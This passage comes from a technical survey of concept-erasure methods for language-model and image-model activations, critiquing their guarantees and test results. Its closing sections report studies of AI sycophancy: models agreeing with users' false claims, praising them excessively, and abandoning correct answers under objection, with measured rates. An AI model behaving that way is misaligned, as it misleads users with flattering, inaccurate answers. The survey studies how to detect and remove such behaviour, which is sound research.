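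LEOPARD and Obliviator aim for an MMD or HSIC of zero, which provably means independence if the kernel is suitable and the value is exactly zero over the whole population. Neither method comes with a proof that training reaches zero. Training uses estimates from samples and may settle on a suboptimal solution. Obliviator and the autoencoder also approximate HSIC with a finite set of random features, and two different distributions can have the same averages on finitely many features. Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

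### What the 2026 guarantee assumes

Simai and colleagues assume that an unknown function f produces each activation from the concept z and a hidden variable u, which represents everything else in the activation. They prove that if a code is independent of the concept, and the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly from the code and the label, then the code contains as much information about the activation as any code independent of the concept can.

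The proof is short. Let H(h | z) be the uncertainty about the activation that remains once we know the concept, measured in bits, and let I(h; v) be the amount of information that the code gives about the activation. For any code that is computed from the activation and independent of the concept,

I(h; v) = H(h | z) − H(h | v, z).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once we know both the code and the concept. It cannot be negative, so no independent code can contain more than H(h | z). Exact reconstruction makes the term zero, so the code reaches this maximum. In the example, the maximum is one bit, the sign of s.

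The theorem therefore assumes independence, the property that would defeat every probe. It shows that if erasure has succeeded and reconstruction is exact, no other information was lost unnecessarily. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee training will produce such a code.

| Condition | What finite data can show | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The code is independent of the concept | Tests can refute this but never confirm it | Some probe can recover the concept, and the theorem does not limit how well |
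| The decoder reconstructs activations exactly | Researchers can measure the error on new examples | The code may have lost information unrelated to the concept |
| The hidden variable u is independent of the concept | No direct test, since nobody observes u, but known correlations count against it | Erasing the concept also removes part of u |
| Different pairs of u and z always give different activations | No direct test, but it implies that a perfect classifier for the concept exists before the edit | Even a perfect code may not preserve all of u |

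Simai and colleagues tested the first condition on two datasets of tweets. The concept was whether a tweet was in African-American or Standard American English. They computed the HSIC between codes and labels, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see how large HSIC gets by chance. They repeated this on 20 samples of each size and counted how many showed a dependence.

| Dataset | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
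|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled for mentions of other users | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Tweets labelled for sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the codes were independent, about one sample in 20 would show a dependence by chance, whatever the sample size. So the first condition fails on both datasets. The remaining dependence is weak, with HSIC at least 67 times lower than for the unedited activations. Testing only 1,000 tweets would not have revealed it.

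The second condition also fails in practice, since reconstruction is never exact. The paper gives an approximate guarantee for this case. If the average squared reconstruction error is at most ε, then u can be recovered from the code and the label with an average squared error of at most L²ε, where L describes how much u can change when the activation changes slightly. Nobody knows L for a real language model, so the bound gives no usable number. The bound also covers only what the code preserves, and there is no corresponding bound on leakage for a code that is almost independent of the label.

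The third condition is doubtful for Bias in Bios, because profession belongs to "everything else" and is correlated with gender. To see how much this matters, Simai and colleagues built artificial data with three hidden numbers and a four-valued concept that depended on the first. A probe on the code stayed at the chance rate of 25% however strong they made the dependence. The first number became harder to recover as the dependence grew, while the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable. In this simple setting, breaking the third condition meant that some other information was lost, but the concept did not leak into the code.

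The 99.4% accuracy of gender probes before erasure is compatible with the fourth. The toxicity labels fit it less well, since probes on unedited activations reached only 86.8%, although a better classifier might exist.

### Is complete nonlinear erasure intractable?

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can hide a concept from nonlinear probes in general without damaging the activations, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. They suspected that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and someone without the key could not tell which part to remove, though someone with the key could still read the concept. Deleting the whole activation would remove the concept along with everything else the activation encodes. If the generating process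 is known, an eraser might cut the links between the concept and the activation.

The 2026 theorem does not refute this conjecture, because it describes what a perfect eraser would achieve, not whether anyone can find one with a feasible amount of computation. Its assumptions allow f to be almost any function that gives different outputs for different inputs, including an encryption scheme with a fixed key. In that case, u itself is a code that meets the theorem's conditions, but computing u from the activation means breaking the encryption. Training would also get no useful signal, because an HSIC estimated from a sample would be close to zero even before erasure.

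The experiments do not resolve the question either, but they suggest that the worst case is less relevant to gender. Gender is not hidden in BERT's representations, since an ordinary probe can predict it from them almost perfectly, and the autoencoder removed most of the gender information that probes can find. It still did not achieve what is conjectured to be infeasible. Profession accuracy dropped from 80% to about 74%, although some loss may be unavoidable when gender and profession are correlated. The tests on tweets also show that codes can still depend on a concept when probes fail to detect it.

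The conjecture is also informal. Belrose and colleagues did not define how much damage is acceptable or how detailed the knowledge of the generating process must be, so it is hard to say exactly what would refute it.

### Edited vectors that do not fit back into the model

Even if erasure is perfect, the resulting vector may be useless for changing what a language model writes, because each layer takes a vector of a fixed size, such as 768 numbers in BERT or 4,096 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. The autoencoder's code has 512. Obliviator's vectors can be far shorter, with only three numbers at one stage of an experiment on a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions. Such vectors can go into a separate classifier, such as one that sorts job applications, but not into the next layer of the model that produced them. LEOPARD's output has the original size, because a projected activation is still a vector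 in the same space, but Saillenfest and Lemberger evaluated it only on stored activations.

The autoencoder's decoder can avoid this problem. If it receives the same label for every example, it produces a full-sized vector that depends on the input only through the code. When Simai and colleagues did this in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, always using the label "non-toxic", the model no longer produced usable text. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding with the original label did as much damage, so the cause was reconstruction error, not the removal of toxicity. A new probe could still predict toxicity from the decoded vectors with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the remaining information about toxicity may be impossible to remove without also removing the topic, because a prompt's topic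 alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy.

A larger code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more token positions, lowered perplexity to 10.9. For most of their experiments on generated text, however, the researchers kept the original activation and added only the difference between two decoded versions:

h + β[D(v, non-toxic) − D(v, toxic)].

With β = 1, the average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and perplexity rose only to 3.81. But this is steering rather than erasure, because the original activation is still part of the sum. Even a code perfectly independent of toxicity would not make the edited activation independent of it.

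## How fully have sycophancy, gender and safety been erased in tests?

In July 2026, Avitan and colleagues reported almost complete erasure of sycophancy, gender and safety from the middle-layer activations of 13 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. After the edit, a nonlinear probe was on average at most 0.2 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common label. But the probe was small and briefly trained, and some of the study's results make sense only if such probes sometimes missed a concept that was still present. The concepts became much harder to detect, but they may not have been fully erased.

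### Staying close to natural activations

The method is called MANCE, for manifold-aware concept erasure. A manifold here is a curved surface inside a larger space, like the two-dimensional surface of a globe in three-dimensional space. Avitan and colleagues assume that activations from ordinary text lie near such a surface, which has far fewer dimensions than the whole activation space. Their manifold constraint hypothesis predicts that if two edits remove a concept equally well, one that stays on the surface will damage other concepts less than one that leaves it.

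The shape of the surface is unknown, so MANCE estimates it separately around each activation. A small patch of a curved surface is nearly flat, so the main directions in which an activation's nearest neighbours vary approximate the directions that run along the surface.

### One round of MANCE

Each of the 60 rounds has four steps:

1. Train a neural-network probe to predict the concept from the current activations. To save time, MANCE does this only every eighth round and otherwise reuses the last probe.
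2. For each activation, compute the probe's gradient, the direction in which a small change would alter the prediction fastest.
3. Find the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary. Keep only the part of the gradient along those directions, with more weight on directions in which the neighbours vary more. Scale the result to length 1 and call it u.
4. Replace the activation h with h − λ(u·h)u.

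The last step resembles projection, which is the case λ = 1. MANCE instead chooses λ so that the activation moves a tenth of the average distance R to its neighbours, with an upper limit of 64:

λ = min(64, 0.1R / |u·h|).

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and its neighbours vary equally in the first two and not at all in the third. If the gradient is (0.6, 0, 0.8), MANCE discards the gradient's third number, which would push the activation off the surface, and u is (1, 0, 0). If R is 2, the activation moves by 0.2, from (0.5, 3, 0) to (0.3, 3, 0), so its component along u shrinks.

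From (0.01, 3, 0), however, the same rule gives λ = 20 and moves the activation to (−0.19, 3, 0), far past zero. This kind of overshoot was common, since λ averaged 29.31 in the study. If u stayed the same, the next round would move the activation back to (0.01, 3, 0). In practice u changes as the probe and the neighbours change, but the formula doesn't guarantee that repeated rounds converge on erasure, so this has to be tested.

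### Two deletions before the first round

Avitan and colleagues' full method, MANCE++, starts with two simpler edits. The first, LEACE, makes the average activation the same with and without the concept. The second deals with differences in variance.

A covariance matrix records how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. Let Σ₁ be this matrix for examples with the concept and Σ₀ for those without. The eigenvectors of Σ₁ − Σ₀ whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value are the directions in which the variances of the two groups differ most. The method projects out the top two.

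In the earlier example with four clusters, the group averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing. But the variances differ. The two clusters with the concept are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and along the diagonal through them the variance is 2 with the concept and 0 without it. Along the other diagonal, it is the reverse. The variance step deletes both diagonals, which removes the concept and everything else stored in that plane. Agreement with a user might be stored like this, because it depends on whether an answer matches the user's opinion, not on either one alone.

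The variance step removes only two directions, although the groups may differ in many more, and it misses differences that do not show up in variances or covariances. The later rounds are meant to remove what is left, but they move each activation by a different amount. This could make the group averages differ again, so LEACE's guarantee no longer applies to the final result.

### The reported results

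For each model and concept, Avitan and colleagues used 7,200 examples for training, 2,400 to decide when to stop training the probes, and 2,400 for testing. After each edit, they trained a new nonlinear probe. The table gives the probes' accuracy, averaged over the 13 models.

| Concept | Majority-class rate | After LEACE | After LEACE and the variance step | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
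| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

The average change in accuracy on the control concepts, in percentage points, was small:

| Erased concept | Control concept | After LEACE | After LEACE and the variance step | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Answer preference | 0.0 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
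| Gender | Profession | +0.2 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

The figures for the full method depend on how much loss the researchers allow on the control concept. Here they allowed up to five points and, among the rounds within that limit, reported the one where the probe came closest to the majority-class rate. For gender in Qwen2.5-1.5B, this limit brought leakage to zero but lowered profession accuracy by 3.0 points, while a one-point limit left 21.5 points of leakage.

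With the five-point limit, leakage across the three concepts averaged 18.6 points for LEACE, 13.7 for INLP and 0.0 for the full method. The comparison with Obliviator is unclear because two tables give different results. In one, Obliviator stays within the limit in all 39 combinations of model and concept, and leakage averages 4.0 points. In the other, it stays within the limit in only 13 combinations, and there is no leakage.

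Avitan and colleagues also erased 40 facial attributes from the vectors of an image model. The full method left no leakage for the attribute "male" when the control concepts had little to do with sex, such as narrow eyes or straight hair. But it left 37.3 points of leakage within the same five-point limit, no better than LEACE, when the control concepts were closely related to sex, such as wearing lipstick or heavy makeup.

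### Probes that missed the concept

In Gemma-3-12B, the probe's accuracy on gender was 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the majority-class rate. After the variance step deleted two more directions, a new probe reached 60.6%.

Deletion cannot add information, so at least 60.6% accuracy was possible after LEACE too. The gap of 6.7 points is several times the sampling error of about one point for 2,400 test examples, so the first probe must have missed information that was there.

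The sycophancy results for Mistral-7B contain a larger contradiction. The reported leakage is 0.0 after LEACE and the variance step. Avitan and colleagues also tested a variant of MANCE that performs the same two deletions but then takes steps in any direction, without staying near the surface. This variant left 36.9 points of leakage, so a probe identified sycophancy about 92% of the time.

Those extra steps depend only on the activation and on probes that are already trained, so they cannot restore a deleted concept. Either the first probe failed and sycophancy was still about 92% readable at the point where the study reports it gone, or the variant did not actually start from the same deletions. Until someone settles which is right, the table's 56.3% figure is doubtful.

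After the variance step, sycophancy probe accuracy for 12 of the 13 models matches the majority-class rate to three decimal places, which is what a probe scores if it gives the same answer for every example. It may do so because there is nothing to find, or because its training stopped before it had learned anything. The accuracy is the same in both cases, so a failed probe could easily go unnoticed.

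### Why the test was lenient

The final test used a weaker probe than the ones MANCE was designed to defeat. The test probe had two layers with 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps, while the probes that guided the edit had 512 hidden units and 800 steps.

Simai and colleagues warn that a weak probe underestimates leakage, making erasure look better than it is. They trained larger probes for up to 200 passes through the data, three times from different starting points, and reported the highest accuracy. In the earlier test on BERT, a small network still identified gender with 98.6% accuracy after LEACE, compared with an average of 74.3% here. The models and the amount of training data differ, but differences between the probes may also explain some of the gap.

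Choosing the best round also favours the eraser. Avitan and colleagues tested the probe after each round and chose the round to report by its accuracy on the test examples, not on a separate set. This can select a round in which the probe happened to fail. Of the 39 tests after LEACE, at least one failed, the one for gender in Gemma-3-12B. If one probe in 39 fails by chance, independently in each round, the probability of at least one failure in 60 rounds is

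1 − (38/39)⁶⁰ ≈ 79%.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so this is only an illustration.

The eraser and the test probe also appear to have been trained on the same 7,200 examples. As with LEACE, the probe may then fail even if the concept can still be detected in the model's representations of new text. A stricter test would apply the finished edit to new examples, train a probe on some of them and test it on the rest.

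Pont and Garth also train a separate probe within each class of the useful task. This check could reveal gender information that remains within a single profession.

The control results are uncertain too. In Gemma-3-12B, profession accuracy fell by 8.7 points after the variance step, but was only 1.0 point below its original level after the full method. The later rounds should not be able to restore lost information about profession, so most of the 8.7-point drop probably came from another poorly trained probe. In the safety tests, accuracy on helpfulness was unchanged to a tenth of a point in 10 of the 13 models. The edit may have been very precise, or the control probe may have predicted the majority class every time, before and after the edit, in which case it could not have detected any damage.

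### Had linear methods already solved sycophancy?

On its own, LEACE did not solve sycophancy, although Avitan and colleagues write that linear methods already had, leaving nothing for MANCE to add. LEACE brought the probe's accuracy down to the majority-class rate in only four of the 13 models. The probe still reached 89.6% in Llama-3.2-3B and 92.0% in Mistral-7B. A linear probe should find almost nothing after LEACE, so most of the remaining information must be nonlinear.

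The statement fits INLP better, because INLP left only 0.3 points of leakage for sycophancy in Mistral-7B, as measured by the same kind of probe. A linear edit can delete nonlinear information if it removes the directions in which that information is stored, so this result does not show that the concept was linear to begin with. In an appendix, the researchers call sycophancy their "primary nonlinear case" and gender the linear baseline, which is hard to reconcile with their main text.

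### What the sycophancy labels record

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a question set from Perez and colleagues in which each prompt gives a user's profile and opinion, followed by a multiple-choice question. A model counts as sycophantic if it picks the answer that matches the user's opinion.

Avitan and colleagues don't say whether their label describes the prompt or the model's own answer. For gender and safety, the majority-class rate is the same in every model, as expected if the label describes the prompt. For sycophancy, it ranges from 52.6% to 67.5% across models, which suggests that the label depends on how each model answered.

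But seven of the models agreed with users at a rate of either 55.0% or 55.1%, which would be an odd coincidence. Perhaps these models chose the same letter nearly every time. In a sample of 300 questions about language research, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* found the answer matching the user's view under A in 163 cases and under B in 137. A model that always picked A would therefore appear sycophantic 54% of the time. If something like this happened, the label would mostly reflect which letter the matching answer was under, and erasing it would have little to do with a tendency to please. This is a guess from the rates, but it could be checked by looking at the models' answers.

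Many of the questions also cover the same topics. According to *When Large Language Models contradict humans* (2023), the three sets combine 32 items on language research, 109 philosophical topics and 17 political ones with various invented identities. If the 12,000 examples came from all three sets, each topic would appear about 76 times on average, and a random split would put the same topics in both the training and test data. The result would then not show that the edit works for opinions on new topics, let alone for other forms of sycophancy.

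### What the safety labels record

Each safety example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, and the control label records which answer the annotators found more helpful.

Language models wrote most of the text. Ji and colleagues report that one model wrote 63.6% of the prompts and another wrote 14.0%. The answers came from Llama models that the team had fine-tuned to follow instructions, not from finished chat models. The edit therefore targets signs of harmful content in this kind of text, and it may not affect whatever a model uses to recognise a dangerous request from a real user.

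### Does staying on the surface help?

With the five-point limit, the variant that can move in any direction left 10.0 points of leakage on average, while the full method left 0.0. This comparison is the main evidence for the manifold hypothesis.

However, the variant also lacks the limit on how far each activation can move. Avitan and colleagues gave it a fixed λ of 29.31, the average from the full method, to make the steps comparable. But the distance moved is λ times the activation's component along the chosen direction, so the same λ can produce a much longer step. The full method may perform better because its steps are shorter, not because it uses the surface. The contradictory result for Mistral-7B is another reason for caution.

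The researchers also measured the shape of the data directly. Around a typical activation, the sycophancy data varied in about 34 to 53 dimensions, far fewer than the activation space has. This fits the hypothesis, but it may partly reflect how repetitive the questions are. The gender data, which come from real biographies, varied in 365 to 461 dimensions. The best direction for detecting sycophancy near a given activation differed from the best overall direction by 77 to 83 degrees on average. This could mean that the surface is curved, but errors in estimating the local directions would also produce large angles, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

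Research on steering gives the idea some independent support. Slides from *CD3 Hack Friday 05 15 26* (2026) summarise experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues on concepts with ordered values. Steering along the surface moved a model's output smoothly from one value to the next, while steering in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent values. The essay *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* argues that following the surface should also cause fewer unintended effects, and cites a toy demonstration by Sarfati and colleagues. Both sources concern steering, so they do not show that following the surface helps to erase a concept.

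### No test of behaviour

MANCE keeps each activation at its original size, so the edited activations could be put back into the model, unlike the shorter vectors Obliviator produces. But Avitan and colleagues edited only stored copies, so their study does not show whether any of the 13 models would flatter users less, treat men and women more equally or respond differently to harmful requests.

Running the edit inside a model would also be slow. In each round, MANCE has to find every new activation's neighbours among the stored activations and work out their main directions. Fitting and applying it to one dataset took about eight minutes on a modern graphics processor, compared with four seconds for LEACE.

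## What is lost when the erased concept is correlated with something useful?

If gender and profession are correlated, making gender linearly unreadable across a whole dataset either makes profession linearly unreadable too or leaves gender readable among people of the same profession. He and colleagues proved this in November 2026. The conflict comes from the data, so a better erasure method cannot remove it.

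### The proof

Take a dataset that contains only nurses and surgeons. Let π₁ be the share of women who are nurses and π₀ the share of men who are nurses. Suppose that gender is linearly unreadable within each profession. By the theorem behind LEACE, female and male nurses then have the same average activation, a, and female and male surgeons have the same average, b. The overall averages are

women: π₁a + (1 − π₁)b

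men: π₀a + (1 − π₀)b

and the difference between them is

(π₁ − π₀)(a − b).

For gender to be linearly unreadable overall, this difference must be zero. If the shares differ, that requires a to equal b, which makes profession linearly unreadable too.

Suppose 80% of the women and 30% of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. A linear profession score averages 2 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender. Women then average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and men 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, a gap of 1 that comes entirely from the difference in their professions.

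### What closing the gap does to a profession score

An eraser such as LEACE has to close that gap. If the score is to keep a profession gap of 2 within each gender, women's scores must fall by 1 relative to men's:

| Group | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses (80% of women) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Female surgeons (20% of women) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Male nurses (30% of men) | 2 | 2.5 |
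| Male surgeons (70% of men) | 0 | 0.5 |

Both genders now average 1.1, but within each profession, men score 1 higher than women, a difference that did not exist before. Female nurses and male surgeons are now 1 apart instead of 2, so they are harder to tell apart, while male nurses and female surgeons are now 3 apart.

He et al. measure the damage with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example (here a nurse) above a random negative one (a surgeon). Random guessing gives 50%. If scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, AUROC is 92% before the edit. After the edit, it is 76% for female nurses against male surgeons and 98% for male nurses against female surgeons. The first kind of pair is much more common because it follows the correlation between gender and occupation. With equal numbers of women and men, overall AUROC falls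 to 83%.

### Nonlinear erasure does not avoid the conflict

The proof covers only linear probes. A neural network might still recover profession after LEACE, but it might recover gender too. Complete erasure would prevent any probe from recovering gender, but it would also cause an unavoidable loss of its own, which Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculated in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

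Suppose 80% of the women and 30% of the men in a dataset are nurses. If the edited activations are independent of gender, any classifier that uses only those activations must label the same share q of women and men as nurses. It therefore misclassifies at least |0.8 − q| of the women and |0.3 − q| of the men. These two error rates add up to at least 0.5 for any q, so the classifier is wrong about at least 25% of one gender. Its overall error rate can still be low if that gender is a small minority of the dataset.

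He and colleagues also extended their own result to complete erasure. If activations are independent of gender but still carry information about profession, anyone who already knows the profession can learn something about gender from the activations.

Requiring equal error rates for both genders, instead of labelling equal shares of each as nurses, avoids this loss of accuracy. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect classifier has equal error rates even if one gender holds the job more often. This is a reason to erase gender within each profession instead of overall.

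### Preserving profession while erasing gender overall

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, a method that makes gender linearly unreadable overall while keeping the covariance between activations and profession exactly the same. With two professions, the difference between their average activations therefore doesn't change. Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE changes the activations least. It works unless the gender and profession differences lie along the same line.

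Suppose the activations (x, y) are already whitened, the gender difference is (1, 1) and the profession difference is (1, 0).

| Edit | Result for (x, y) | Profession difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| SPLINCE | (x − y, 0) | (1, 0) |

SPLINCE preserves the profession difference, but both results contain only the number x − y, so a new linear probe can learn the same predictions from either. Holstege and colleagues proved that this holds in general for linear classifiers retrained without a penalty on large weights. SPLINCE can help where retraining cannot compensate, as in a language model whose later layers stay fixed. In their tests, it did better than earlier methods on Bias in Bios and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations.

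The impossibility result also applies to SPLINCE, which preserves the profession gap and closes the overall gender gap. Female and male averages must therefore differ within at least one profession.

### Erasing gender within each profession

Task-conditional LEACE, introduced by He and colleagues, applies LEACE to two gender labels at once, one that varies only among nurses and one that varies only among surgeons. This removes up to two directions and makes the average activations for women and men equal within each profession. Fitting the edit requires both gender and profession labels, but applying it doesn't require knowing a new person's profession, because the same edit is used for every activation.

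An earlier method, in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), fits a separate eraser for each label while a network trains. It refits the erasers every five passes through the data, because the network could otherwise learn to store the private information in directions that the old ones do not cover.

Task-conditional LEACE does not remove the gender information that profession implies. In the example, the overall gender gap of 1 remains. This may be acceptable if the recipient of the activations is supposed to learn each person's profession anyway, since profession alone predicts gender with an AUROC of (1 + |π₁ − π₀|)/2, which is 75% here. But the gap matters to an employer who wants to select women and men at equal rates. Nonlinear information about gender can also remain within each profession.

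Erasing gender within each profession also protects only gender. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) proved that if the task label is inherently uncertain, any representation useful for predicting it must leak information about some attribute other than that label.

Pont and Garth propose separating the two concepts before erasing one. They measure how much harder it becomes to predict profession from the activations when LEACE removes gender, then train a transformation that reduces this interference. Across several datasets and erasers, the transformation raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 points, with about the same leakage of the erased concept. It can reduce avoidable damage, but the impossibility result still applies to the transformed activations.

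### Evidence from image models

He and colleagues tested their claims on vectors from image models, so their figures do not cover gender, profession or language models. Their main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The useful property was a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube. The two are strongly correlated because doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

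| AUROC | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Tube, overall | 93.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |

Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of the damage that LEACE did to a linear probe's diagnostic performance. Both methods left tubes about equally detectable within each diagnosis, still far above chance. The neural network lost little diagnostic performance with either method, as expected if LEACE mainly hides the diagnosis from linear models.

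The last row shows that, after LEACE, the vectors still contain information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis provides. The overall tube figures would be misleading on their own, because LEACE's AUROC of 80.4% is lower than the 88.6% obtained from the diagnosis alone.

Some of the remaining linear leakage came from applying the erasers to new patients. To exclude this, the researchers fitted the erasers on the same vectors they then probed. A linear probe still reached 56.4% and 53.0% in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, compared with 50.2% and 48.3% after task-conditional LEACE. These gaps are small but in the direction the proof predicts.

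A cruder method uses each image's tube label to subtract the difference between the overall averages for images with and without tubes. This made tubes 6.6 to 14.2 points more detectable among images with the same diagnosis than they were in the unedited vectors. The same thing happens in the nurse example, where shifting all women's scores relative to men's creates a gender difference within each profession.

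The benefit depends on a strong correlation. The team also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in four image models. In the most correlated third of the pairs, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of the damage to comparisons between people who differed in the erased attribute. In the least correlated third, it did slightly more damage than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one. The planned statistical test over all pairs did not confirm an improvement.

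The X-ray result is also based on few images with a tube but no collapsed lung. Each test set had only 34, and the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 such images. An eraser for Bias in Bios could have the same difficulty in occupations with few women or few men.

### How much information can perfect erasure keep?

The limit of H(h | z) bits on the autoencoder's code applies to any code that is independent of gender. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) had already derived this bound and examined when an eraser can reach it.

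A simple example has four equally likely activations, two for each gender, which could represent female nurses, female surgeons, male nurses and male surgeons. An eraser can map all nurses to one output and all surgeons to another. The output then contains one bit of information about the activation, the most possible without revealing anything about gender. Profession is fully preserved because it is not correlated with gender in this example.

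More generally, the paper requires that women's and men's activations have the same list of probabilities, in any order. The eraser can then give each woman's activation the same output as an equally likely man's activation. With shares of 0.8 and 0.3, the lists are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), so no such matching exists. The paper concludes that the bound is then out of reach, but this is true only if each activation always has the same output. A randomised eraser can reach the bound with three outputs:

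| Output | Share of each gender | Women with this output | Men with this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | nurses | surgeons |
| B | 20% | surgeons | nurses |
| C | 10% | nurses | nurses |

Female nurses get A seven times out of eight and otherwise C. Male nurses get B two times out of three and otherwise C. Each output is equally common in both genders, so it gives no information about gender. The output and the gender together determine the profession, so if there are equal numbers of women and men, the code contains the maximum of 0.80 bits.

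Yet this code hardly helps to predict profession. Everyone with output C is a nurse, but only half of the people with A or B are, so the best guess is right 55% of the time, no better than always guessing "nurse". Another code could label half of each gender as nurses, choosing actual nurses first. It would contain only 0.32 bits about the activation, but its labels would be right 75% of the time, the most that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows here. The 2025 bound therefore limits the total information that survives, but we can infer little from it about how much of that information concerns profession.

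If some leakage is acceptable, a code can contain more than H(h | z) bits, but each additional bit adds at least one bit of leakage about gender.

The theory also assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that each occurs with only one gender. The paper justifies the first assumption for word vectors by noting that English has a finite number of words. A language model's activations depend on the whole preceding text, so a researcher would see most of them only once and could not estimate how often each occurs. If we instead treat activations as continuous, H(h | z) is generally infinite and the bound sets no limit.

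In tests on artificial data with a finite set of vectors, the paper's method reached the bound when the two groups had matching probabilities. On GloVe word vectors, it had to estimate the probabilities from samples, and it left less information about gender than LEACE or INLP did. But under the theory, any matching between equally likely activations is optimal, even a random one. A random matching could preserve as much information as the bound allows and still produce vectors that a language model's later layers could not use.

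## Is there a single sycophancy direction to remove?

There is probably no single sycophancy direction to remove. A 2025 study of five models found that agreeing with a false claim and flattering the user lay along nearly perpendicular directions, so projecting out one would leave the other almost intact. For a third behaviour, giving up a correct answer when challenged, a September 2026 study of two small models found no usable direction.

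### Three behaviours with one name

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model calls the user brilliant and answers 5. This response both agrees with a false claim and praises the user excessively, and a model could do either without the other.

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, measures excessive praise by comparing the praise in a response with what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. Praise for solving 5 + 5 may suit a child but not a mathematics professor. By this measure, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Claude's was 41.9% in moral reasoning and 0.3% in chemistry.

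In the third behaviour, the model first answers correctly, then switches to a wrong answer because the user objects, even if the user suggests no alternative. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tested four scripted objections on trivia questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave up 41.8% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-1B 43.1%. Simple doubt ("Are you sure?") worked best on Qwen, while an emotional appeal worked best on Llama.

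### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user suggested no answer. They varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response contained praise, then computed a difference of means between the examples of each behaviour and all other examples.

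In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. (The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.) By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat from layer 30. The cosine between the direction for praise and either agreement direction stayed below 0.2 throughout. The pattern was similar in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

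The researchers then steered three models along each direction. The table shows how much the frequency of the targeted behaviour changed, in percentage points averaged across layers. The largest change in another behaviour is in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
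| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Projection supported the same conclusion. In later layers, removing the directions for one behaviour made that behaviour undetectable along its difference of means, while the other two remained detectable.

The separation was less clear in longer conversations. On SYCON-Bench, where a user presses a false assumption over several turns, steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But the two directions increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 per conversation.

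### Two directions could come from two general signals

These results show that sycophantic and genuine agreement can be told apart, but they could arise without a dedicated sycophancy direction. Suppose a model represents only whether a response agrees with the user (with strength a) and whether it is correct (with strength t), along perpendicular directions.

| Response | Activation |
|---|---|
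| Genuine agreement | (a, t) |
| Sycophantic agreement | (a, −t) |
| Correct disagreement | (−a, t) |
| Incorrect disagreement | (−a, −t) |

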